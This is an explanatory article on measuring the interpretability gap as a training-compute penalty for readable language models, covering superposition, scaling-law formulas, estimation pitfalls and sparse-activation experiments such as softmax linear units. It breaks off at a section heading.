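# Measuring the capability cost of interpretable AI models in training compute

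## What the interpretability gap is and why it is measured in compute

The interpretability gap is the difference in capability between an AI model built so that people can read its internal workings and a baseline model trained with the same amount of compute but without that constraint. The gap can be expressed as a compute penalty, k, which is the factor by which a developer must increase training compute for the readable model to perform as well as the baseline. A k of 1 means the readable model needs no extra compute, while a k of 10 means it needs ten times as much to reach the same performance.

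These models are neural networks, which do arithmetic on lists of numbers in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers in its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is the unit that computes one such sum. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the network's error. Nothing in this procedure favours weights that a person could understand.

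The standard measure of a language model's error is its loss. The model processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, and 1.39 if that probability is always 1/4. A lower loss is better. Researchers compare models on held-out text, which is text not used in training.

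Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (single operations on decimal numbers). Multiplying by one weight and adding the result to a running total takes two FLOPs, so a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion to process one token. Training takes about three times as many per token because it also involves calculating how each weight should change. Training runs process trillions of tokens.

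### Explaining a finished model and building a readable one

People who want to understand a network can train it as usual and study it afterwards, or they can build it to be easier to understand. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an explanation made after training as a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the original's behaviour. She objects that it can do so without working the way the original does. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with. An explanatory model could match the predictions closely with a rule about race, although the original never uses race.

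Tools that look inside the network have a related problem. For example, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to test whether they contain some piece of information. A probe can find the information with perfect accuracy even when the network doesn't use it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

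A model is interpretable by design when it computes its output through parts a person can read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, offers a usable test: those parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A model can pass this test without being understandable as a whole. Madsen and colleagues, for example, present a design that passes every prediction through a layer of named concepts. They promise answers to specified questions about an output, but state that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

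Other designs remove most of the connections between neurons or make the network modular. A modular network, in this sense, keeps different functions in separate, identifiable parts, and a routing step selects which parts handle a given input, so a person can trace which ones were involved. Dividing a network into parts is not enough to make it modular. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, but Gao and colleagues note that developers usually train the router to balance the load among the experts. An individual expert therefore need not have a function that a person could name.

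### Superposition as a reason to expect a cost

The main theoretical reason to expect k above 1 is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which a network has a single number to record two features. Here the features are French and dogs, and each appears independently with probability p. If the network uses the number only for French and always guesses that there is no dog, it is wrong whenever a dog appears, so its average error is p. It could instead share the number, writing +1 for French, −1 for a dog and 0 for neither, and have the next step read positive values as French and negative values as a dog. This code fails only when both are present, because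 +1 and −1 cancel to 0, which the next step reads as neither. That happens with probability p², and the network is then wrong about both features, so the average error is 2p². Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. If each feature appears once in a hundred inputs, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty.

Representing two features with one number helps the network but makes the number harder to interpret, because it no longer has a single meaning. Even the best linear readout recovers only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

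Larger toy networks learn codes of this kind through training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the network also stored others along overlapping directions, which occasionally caused it to confuse one feature with another. Language is full of rare features. The paper gives its own authors as an example, since language models have learned about several of them even though their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens.

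If a designer forces each neuron to carry one meaning, a network of fixed size can represent fewer features, so its loss should rise. Keeping all the features would take more neurons and therefore more compute. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from toy networks with a simple penalty on neuron activity, but this raised the loss, and they expected "a large performance cost" in real models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treat overlap between features as part of the reason bigger models work better. In their toy model, when all features share space, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width because the features overlap less in wider layers.

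*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a leading account of how language models arrange their features. But the hypothesis leaves open the possibility of making a model more readable without losing much capability. Shi and colleagues distinguish superposition from a milder condition in which the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Every neuron then responds to several features, but a rotation restores one meaning per neuron with no loss of information. Elhage and colleagues argue that training should settle where a little more or less superposition makes no difference to the loss, so a designer ought to be able to remove a small amount with almost no effect on performance. Their prediction of a large drop in capability also applies to a fixed number of neurons. A mixture of experts has many neurons but uses only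 a few of them at a time, which might make it practical to dedicate neurons to single features.

Experiments on toy networks also give mixed results. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), some networks whose neurons mostly had single meanings reached a slightly lower loss than networks whose neurons more often had several. Adding neurons to each layer also made neurons more likely to have a single meaning, but it required more compute, and the first attempts to save that compute by switching most neurons off hurt performance badly. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which performance improved as neurons took on more meanings and another that found the opposite association, and it calls the question unsettled.

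### Rudin's argument that the cost is not necessary

Rudin's 2018 paper calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. Her argument uses what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose accuracy on a given data set is within some chosen margin of the best. Because data are finite, many quite different models can fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains models that simpler functions can approximate closely enough to belong to the set too. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, makes the argument geometrically. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance. Then each ball of that radius that fits inside the set of good models contains at least one simple model, so the more separate balls fit, the more simple and accurate models there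 must be.

Rudin's best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of if-then rules, found a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two make true and false predictions at similar rates. Rudin extends the claim to images with networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks from which her colleagues derived them.

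She has since explained where the argument is strongest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the abundance of good models to noise, as in crime or medical data, where the same facts can precede different outcomes. When the input determines the answer, there may be fewer good models. She puts computer vision and language processing in this group and observes that enormously complex networks dominate both. This classification fits naming the object in a picture better than it fits next-token prediction, since most sentences can continue in several ways. It is therefore unclear what her theory predicts for language models, which matter most here.

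Some people who build large networks have nonetheless taken up the idea. Madsen and colleagues observe that large networks with equal performance can differ widely internally, and they use training constraints to steer towards the ones they can read. However, the existence of many equally good networks does not show that any of them is readable, and Rudin grants that readable models can take more computation and expertise to find. A measured k reflects what a particular training method found. If k is high, either no good readable model exists at that size or the training method failed to find one.

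### Three ways to state the cost

The simplest way to state the gap is as the number of benchmark points lost. This is easy to read off a table of test scores, but a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a 5% improvement on one benchmark may reflect a larger gain in capability than 5% on another. Even on a single benchmark, a drop from 95% to 90% doubles the errors, while a drop from 55% to 50% increases them by about a ninth.

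A second way is to give the size of the smaller ordinary model that performs equally well. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did this for language models with a new activation function, which is the step applied after each layer's weighted sums. The new function let strongly active neurons suppress weak ones, which pushed features onto single neurons. With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. An extra rescaling step restored the performance, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues suspected it did so partly by letting superposition return in the smaller activations.

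Developers pay for compute, not model size. If the proportion holds as the models grow, making up for a 30–50% loss in equivalent size takes a model 1.4 to 2 times as large. Training it takes 1.4 to 2 times the compute on the same amount of text, or 2 to 4 times if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model. Size is also a misleading way to compare different designs, because a mixture of experts leaves most of its weights idle on any one token and a sparse network has few weights to begin with. *Toy Models of Superposition* also identifies flops, rather than neurons, as the fundamental constraint.

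The third way is to state the extra training compute directly. Davidson and colleagues did this for improvements by asking how much more compute an unimproved model would have needed to reach the same score. They called the ratio the compute-equivalent gain. The compute penalty applies the same reasoning to a change that lowers performance, and its exact formula depends on which model's performance sets the target. The general idea is older. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) defined effective compute in terms of how far 2012 methods would have to be scaled up to match the models of 2018.

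Compute works as a common measure because performance rises with it fairly regularly and every design uses it. A network with few connections, one with a concept layer and one made of modules have little in common, but the compute used to train each can be counted in FLOPs. It can also be converted to money. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. For a training run at that price, a k of 2 adds $50 million and a k of 10 adds $450 million.

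The conversion to compute is rough. Gao and colleagues note that networks with sparse weights often run inefficiently on current hardware, so a FLOP in such a network can take more hardware time than a FLOP in an ordinary one. The count also leaves out labour, such as labelling text with concepts. A ratio that holds on one benchmark may not hold on another, so any single k for "capability" depends on the choice of test.

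### Why the size of the penalty matters to a developer

AI safety researchers have an older and broader term for costs of this kind, the alignment tax. LessWrong defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it do what people intend) compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be developer time, compute or lost performance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes persuading developers to pay the tax from reducing it until they are willing to.

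How large a gap developers will accept depends on what the model is for. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike prefers to count lost performance as extra compute at the time of use. He argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another company's model. He thinks a much larger tax is acceptable for systems that do alignment research, which have no customers to lose. If that research costs 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. Rudin similarly argues that interpretable models are worth the extra analyst and computer time in courts and hospitals, where a flawed model costs more. She also suggests requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would make companies measure the gap.

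A developer also needs to know whether k changes with size, because a penalty that is tolerable in a small trial may not be in a run a thousand times larger. Published results differ. Elhage and colleagues found that the penalty was greater for larger models when they used the new activation function alone. Madsen and colleagues report a small, fixed offset for their concept layer across a thousandfold range of compute. According to Gao and colleagues, most other interpretable designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

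## How the compute penalty is defined and calculated

An exact definition of the compute penalty uses two loss curves. Let L₀(C) be the lowest loss that the baseline design reaches with training compute C, and L₁(C) the lowest loss that the constrained design reaches with the same compute. The penalty k(C) is the number that satisfies

L₁(k(C) · C) = L₀(C)

Suppose a baseline trained with 10^20 FLOPs reaches a loss of 3.0, and the constrained design first reaches that loss at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The penalty k at 10^20 FLOPs is then 3. It may be different at 10^24 FLOPs, so a single value fully describes a design's penalty only if k is the same at every compute level.

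The compute penalty k is the reciprocal of the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues calculate at one budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f, such that one training method needs compute C/f(C) to match what another achieves with C. If the method using C is the baseline and the other is the constrained design, f is below 1 and k(C) = 1/f(C). Swapping the two methods gives a gain above 1 that equals k, but as a function of the constrained model's budget instead of the baseline's. The difference matters only if k changes with compute.

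On a plot of loss against the logarithm of compute, a constant penalty k shifts the constrained model's whole curve to the right of the baseline's by log k. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows better training software as a shift to the left. Relative to the baseline, the constrained model's effective compute is its training compute divided by the penalty.

### The penalty when loss follows a power law

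Loss usually falls with compute along a curve close to

L = E + A · C^(−a)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, mostly because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute increases.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, derives this curve from a law with separate terms for model size and data, L = E + P · N^(−α) + Q · D^(−β), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND FLOPs. Choosing N and D to minimise the loss at a fixed compute budget gives a law that depends only on compute, with a = αβ/(α + β). DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, the usual reference for such fits, found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives a = 0.154.

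If both designs have the same floor, subtracting it from each side of the definition leaves

A₁ · (kC)^(−a₁) = A₀ · C^(−a₀)

and solving for k gives

k = (A₁/A₀)^(1/a₁) · C^(a₀/a₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and k is the same at every scale. The remaining factor magnifies small differences in loss because 1/a is large. At a = 0.154, a constrained model with 10% more reducible loss than its baseline has a k of 1.1^6.5, or about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues measured a smaller exponent, 0.093, for their own small models, which would give a k of 2.8 for the same 10% difference.

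If the two exponents differ, k depends on scale. For example, if the baseline's exponent is 0.154 and the constrained model's is 0.14, k grows as C^0.1, which means it doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. A penalty of 3 measured at 10^20 FLOPs therefore becomes about 12 at 10^26. If the constrained model has the larger exponent, k shrinks as compute increases and eventually falls below 1.

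A constraint could also raise the floor, for example by forcing every prediction through a channel that is too narrow however large the rest of the model becomes. The formula above then no longer applies. Suppose the baseline follows the Chinchilla curve and the constrained model differs only in having a floor 0.1 higher. To match the baseline when its reducible loss is r, the constrained model has to come within r − 0.1 of its own floor, so k = (r/(r − 0.1))^6.5.

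| Baseline compute (FLOPs) | Baseline's reducible loss | Compute penalty k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^19 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 × 10^21 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 2 × 10^24 | 0.2 | 91 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 0.1 | no finite value |

At the smallest budget, this design would be hard to distinguish from one with a constant penalty of 2. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain function is undefined where one method's performance levels off, and k is undefined there too.

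Earlier work in classical machine learning defined the price of interpretability without reference to compute. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Delarue, Jaillet and Martin, 2019) treats a model as the end of a sequence of simple steps, such as adding one variable at a time to a linear formula. It scores interpretability by those steps and defines the price as the accuracy a user gives up for a better score. Clustering sorts data points into groups around central points, and an explainable clustering has to define its groups by a tree of thresholds on single variables. Its price is the worst-case ratio of the cost of the best such clustering to the cost of the best unrestricted one. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved that for one standard cost measure and n groups the price is at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 2 for two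 groups and about 3.8 for ten. Both approaches compare the best models that exist at each level of restriction, so extra computation cannot lower the price. The compute penalty measures how much more training compute is needed to recover the lost performance. Nobody has proved a bound on it for language models, so researchers have to estimate it from training runs.

### Converting a gap in loss into a penalty

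Training a constrained model until it catches up with its baseline can be expensive. It is often cheaper to train both with the same compute and convert the difference in loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, provide a tool for this. They fit the ratio of two losses at equal compute as a power law of its own:

G(C) = L₁(C)/L₀(C) = γ · C^(a₀ − a₁)

Here γ is the initial disparity. The gap widens with scale if the exponent is positive and narrows if it is negative. Held and colleagues interpret the sign only when it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

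They mainly used the method to compare how the same models perform on different kinds of test text. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, performance in the humanities and social sciences moved closer to performance in science and engineering as compute grew. On regional varieties of English, the gap with American English narrowed for Canada and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. They also applied the method to training techniques, which is closer to the comparison here.

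For power laws, k(C) = G(C)^(1/a₁), where G and a₁ must both refer to either the reducible loss or a total loss fitted without a floor. Using one for G and the other for a₁ can produce a false trend. If a constrained model always has 10% more reducible loss than the Chinchilla curve, k is 1.9 everywhere. Where the baseline's reducible loss is 1.0, the constrained and baseline total losses are 2.79 and 2.69, a gap of 3.7%. Where it is 0.1, they are 1.80 and 1.79, a gap of 0.6%. Judged by the ratio of total losses, the penalty would seem to be almost disappearing, although the developer would still need 1.9 times the compute.

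### Estimating the curves from training runs

L₀ and L₁ are the lowest losses at each compute budget, so a researcher first has to find the best way to allocate the compute. The main choice is between a larger model and more text. With 10^19 FLOPs, a model with 100 million weights can train on about 17 billion tokens, and one with 400 million weights on about 4 billion. The loss will be higher than necessary if the model is too small to make full use of its text or too large to train on enough of it.

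An equal-compute sweep finds the best model size for a compute budget by trial. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher trains models of several sizes at one budget, plots their losses against the logarithm of size, and fits a parabola to the U-shaped result. The parabola's lowest point gives the best size. Repeating this at several budgets shows how the best size grows with the budget, and fitting a power law to the lowest losses gives the loss curve. Held and colleagues trained 85 models this way on each of three text collections, at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs.

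Each design needs its own sweep, because a constraint can change the best model size. Even changing the optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights, can shift it. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the best model was larger with several newer optimizers than with Adam, an older standard.

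Czech and colleagues show that the parabola, which is an approximation, misplaces the best size when extra weights and extra text reduce the loss at different rates, and that the error grows when the sweep covers a wider range of sizes. Sweeps not centred on the best size add a further error. On the published sweeps for Meta's Llama 3, fitting parabolas gave a recommended amount of text about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole surface. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million. On the Chinchilla data, the waste was 37.9%.

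Errors of this size can be mistaken for a compute penalty. A run that wastes 37.9% of its compute does no better than a well-sized run with 62.1% as much. If a researcher misjudged the size of the constrained model that badly but sized the baseline correctly, k would be 1.6 even if the constraint required no extra compute. The error can also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that developers who followed an influential 2020 sizing rule, which put too much compute into model size and too little into training text, would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 2023 budgets, and more at larger ones.

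Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the law for N and D directly to all the runs. Researchers have often avoided this because it means estimating five constants at once. But for any given α and β, the formula is linear in the other three constants, so least squares finds them immediately and the computer only has to search over α and β.

#### Reading off the penalty

Once both curves are fitted, k is the horizontal distance between them. To save money, many researchers fit only the baseline's curve and then locate the other design's runs on it. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare eleven optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For each model size, they fitted a curve showing how the loss of AdamW, the standard optimizer, changes with the amount of training text. For every run with another optimizer, they calculated how much text AdamW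 would have needed to reach the same loss, then took the ratio of the two amounts. The same method works for a constrained model and its baseline.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) draw straight lines between neighbouring baseline runs on logarithmic axes instead of fitting a curve. For example, suppose baselines trained with 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs reach losses of 3.2 and 2.9, and a constrained model trained with 10^19 FLOPs reaches 3.0. The line between the baselines reaches a loss of 3.0 at 4.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, so k is 10/4.5, or about 2.2. This value of k applies to a baseline budget of 4.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, not 10^19.

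Published results sometimes allow only a bound. Davidson and colleagues often had just a table of scores, so they looked for an enhanced model that beat a larger model without the enhancement. The gain was then at least the ratio of the two models' training compute. Similarly, if a constrained model trained with five times the baseline's compute still scores lower than the baseline, the compute penalty k is above 5.

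A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the ratio. The researcher randomly resamples the existing runs, with repeats allowed, then refits the curves and recalculates the ratio, repeating this hundreds of times. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) used 500 samples to compare the AdamW optimizer with the newer Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a loss of 2.635, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63.

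Such an interval covers only the scatter of the runs around the curve. It excludes errors in the curve's shape and in the researcher's setup of each method, which can be much larger. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting each method separately gives unstable results, because a change in a coefficient can compensate for a change in its exponent. It proposes using the same exponents for all methods and giving each method two factors, one that multiplies the model's size to give its effective size and one that does the same for the amount of training text. In such a law, k is 1 divided by the product of the two factors. This makes the fit more stable, but it also assumes that k is constant, so the fit cannot show whether a penalty grows.

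### Savings and penalties as percentages

Papers often state these ratios as percentages, which are easy to misread. The same gap can be described as the baseline needing p% less compute or the constrained model needing q% more. The percentages differ because p is a share of the constrained model's larger budget, while q is a share of the baseline's smaller one. With p written as a fraction, the ratio k is 1/(1 − p). If the baseline needs 50% less compute, k is 2 and the constrained model needs 100% more. If the baseline needs 90% less, k is 10 and the constrained model needs 900% more.

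The optimizer papers report compute differences in several ways. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the training FLOPs. Muon needed 48% less compute, or equivalently AdamW needed 92% more, a ratio of 1.9. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a ratio of 1.4 as a 40% saving because it divides the difference by the smaller budget. Dividing by the larger budget, as is usual for a saving, gives 29%. The percentages are similar when the gap is small, but a reader who mistook "90% less" for "90% more" would put k at 1.9 instead of 10.

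### A measured penalty that grows with scale

The clearest measured case of a multiplier that changes with compute comes from outside interpretability research. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Here, the transformer is the baseline and the LSTM has the penalty.

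They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. For each design, they tested eight learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at a range of model sizes and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. Each model trained on 40 tokens per weight, about twice the usual recommendation. From all the training curves, they kept the points that no other point beat at equal or lower compute, rather than running equal-compute sweeps. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points above 10^16 FLOPs.

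The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much at 2.5. These ratios are consistent with the formula for k. A transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach 2.5 as to reach 3.4, and 27^(0.093/0.067 − 1) is about 3.6. Multiplying 7.9 by this factor gives about 28.5.

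The direction of the trend is more certain than the two multipliers. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the fitted lines give a ratio of 7.9, but the individual training curves give 5.9. A transformer reaches that loss at about 10^15 FLOPs, which is below the range of the fit. The multiplier of 29, at a loss of 2.5, seems to depend partly on extrapolation, because the fitted line has an LSTM reaching that loss only near 10^18 FLOPs, while the largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 by the 6ND rule. The exponents have narrow intervals, at most 0.001 either way, and barely depend on the assumed loss floor. Gundlach and colleagues consider tuning a larger source of uncertainty, because they found little literature on how to scale LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables neurons during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

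Extrapolation magnifies uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic advances they studied, including the move to transformers, together amount to a factor of 3,360 at 2023 budgets. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, gives estimates from 485 to 35,860.

Such growth does not always occur. In the same experiments, modern transformers and a version without four later improvements had similar exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* divides advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent. An interpretability constraint could belong to either group, and an experiment at a single scale cannot determine which.

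The combined penalty for several changes can also differ from the product of their separate penalties. Gundlach and colleagues measured the individual effects of changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer. At the easier threshold, the product of these effects is 21.7, but the effect of all the changes together is 7.9. So if two interpretability constraints each have a k of 2, a model with both may have a k far from 4.

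### Under-tuned baselines

A badly tuned baseline makes the measured k too small. Researchers have to choose settings, such as the learning rate, for every training method. If poor settings waste half of the baseline's compute, a constrained design with a true penalty of 2 appears to need no extra compute.

Research on optimizers shows that errors of this size are common. Many papers had reported that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that a widely copied AdamW recipe used a poor learning rate, and that correcting this one setting made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. They tuned each of eleven optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup was only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

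Giving both methods the same settings can still bias the comparison, because the best settings can differ between methods. For example, the best weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero) was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. A constrained model that inherits its baseline's settings may therefore look worse than it is, which makes k too large. Comparing unfinished runs is also unreliable, because the loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

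Small errors in loss produce large errors in estimated compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that at a scaling exponent of 0.05, which some studies of total loss find, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in estimated compute.

Tuning can also create or hide a trend. Wen and colleagues saw Muon's advantage shrink as models grew, and their fitted curves suggest it would disappear by 7 billion weights. Held and colleagues reproduced the decline in a smaller test with settings from Wen's study. Qiu and colleagues instead adjusted the settings to each model's width and depth by theoretical rules, and the advantage stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they used the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

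The disagreement is larger for plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports exponents of 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for gradient descent in a small transformer experiment with a constant learning rate. Taken literally, these values would make the penalty grow about 1,600-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues used settings that another group had found to work well for gradient descent, and measured a penalty of 1.67 and almost no difference in exponent.

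An estimate of k from a single scale with borrowed settings is therefore weak evidence, whether it is high or low. Researchers usually know how to train the baseline well because many groups have spent years on it, but much less work has gone into training a new interpretable design. Early estimates of k are thus more likely to be too high than too low, unless the designers tune only their own model.

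### Whether equal loss means equal capability

The definition of k uses loss because loss changes smoothly with compute, but developers care about what a model can do. Held and colleagues tested the link between loss and capability on MMLU. They first fitted the loss on the correct answers as a function of compute, then accuracy as an S-shaped function of that loss. The relationship held for three model families from other developers that they had not used in the fit. They found similar curves on other multiple-choice benchmarks.

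How closely loss tracks compute depends on how the test is scored. When Held and colleagues scored only the letter of the chosen answer, compute explained 28% of the variation in loss. Scoring the letter together with the full text of the answer raised this to 61%, with almost the same maximum accuracy. The models tested were all ordinary language models, and a model with a very different internal structure may not follow the same curve from loss to accuracy. A measured k is therefore more convincing if it holds on benchmarks as well as on loss.

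Benchmarks may be too coarse to confirm a small penalty. Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-weight model had a lower loss when trained with Muon than with AdamW, a gain equivalent to about 10% more training text. Yet the Muon version's average score on ten benchmarks was slightly lower, at 66.98 compared with 67.15.

Average loss can also conceal a large deficit in one subject. Rathi and Radford trained models on text from which they had removed medical content token by token, with the aim of making the models bad at medicine and nothing else. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less compute. On general knowledge questions outside medicine they saw no noticeable loss. A constraint meant to make a model readable could have a similarly uneven effect, for example by hurting rare topics more than common ones, and an average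 over ordinary web text would barely register it. (The factor of 7,000 may itself be an extrapolation, since the models they describe, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, span a factor of only about 900 in compute.)

Davidson and colleagues found that the compute equivalent of an improvement also depends on the test. Training a model on human feedback improved its instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times as much training compute would have, but brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

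### Which compute to count

The 6ND rule assumes the model uses every weight for every token. Many models do not, so the choice of which weights to count can change k by a large factor. For mixtures of experts, researchers commonly replace N with the number of weights active on a given token. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* does this and also leaves out the weights that store the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model's weights.

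Lu distinguishes two meanings of "compute". Logical compute is the arithmetic that a dense version of the model would need, with every weight in use and the same numerical precision throughout. The physical burden is the time, power and hardware that a real training run takes. Lu argues that scaling laws should use logical compute and treat sparsity and better software as ways to deliver it more efficiently. Otherwise every engineering advance would change the unit of measurement.

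Choosing which operations to count is difficult for interpretable models, because sparsity is often the constraint itself. Suppose nine out of ten weights in a network are zero, and its non-zero weights alone require twice as many operations as its dense baseline needs in total. Counting only those operations gives a k of 2. Ordinary chips also multiply by the zeros, and counting every multiplication gives a k of 20. A researcher who wants to know how much the constraint limits learning has reason to prefer the lower figure, since better hardware could in principle skip the zeros. The higher figure is closer to the compute a developer would need to train such a model today.

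Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by the number of tokens they needed and left out the extra work per step, which good implementations keep below 10%. Some work also falls outside the training run. Rathi and Radford needed a classifier to label their training text, although running it took only a small fraction of the training compute. An interpretable design that relies on labelled concepts needs similar preparation. If the compute for this preparation is fixed, its share of the total shrinks as the run grows, but if every training token needs a label, the compute grows with the training text.

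## Training experiments with sparse models

In a sparse model, most of the weights or most of the neurons' outputs are zero or close to zero. Sparsity works against superposition because a neuron with few connections, or one that is inactive on most inputs, is less likely to carry several unrelated meanings. Researchers at Anthropic tried a mild form of sparsity in 2022, a team at OpenAI tried a much stricter form in 2025, and Simon Schug of Princeton University tried another in 2026. The effects on compute they report range from a reduction to a thousandfold increase.

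All of the experiments modified a transformer. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feedforward step, in which a large set of neurons processes each token separately. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and both steps read these numbers and add to them. Researchers call each position in the list a channel.

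### Softmax linear units

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function of the feedforward neurons. The usual function, GeLU, treats each neuron separately. It multiplies the neuron's input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes that number depend on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

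The fractions that multiply the inputs add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron reduces the output of the others. If four neurons have inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), each 4 is multiplied by about 0.48 and each 1 by about 0.02, because e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ is about 2.7. The outputs are about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which the paper rounds to (2, 0, 2, 0).

SoLU also weakens any feature spread over several neurons. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A signal of the same total strength spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its strength. A network therefore loses less of a feature's signal if the feature has its own neuron.

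#### The cost with and without normalisation

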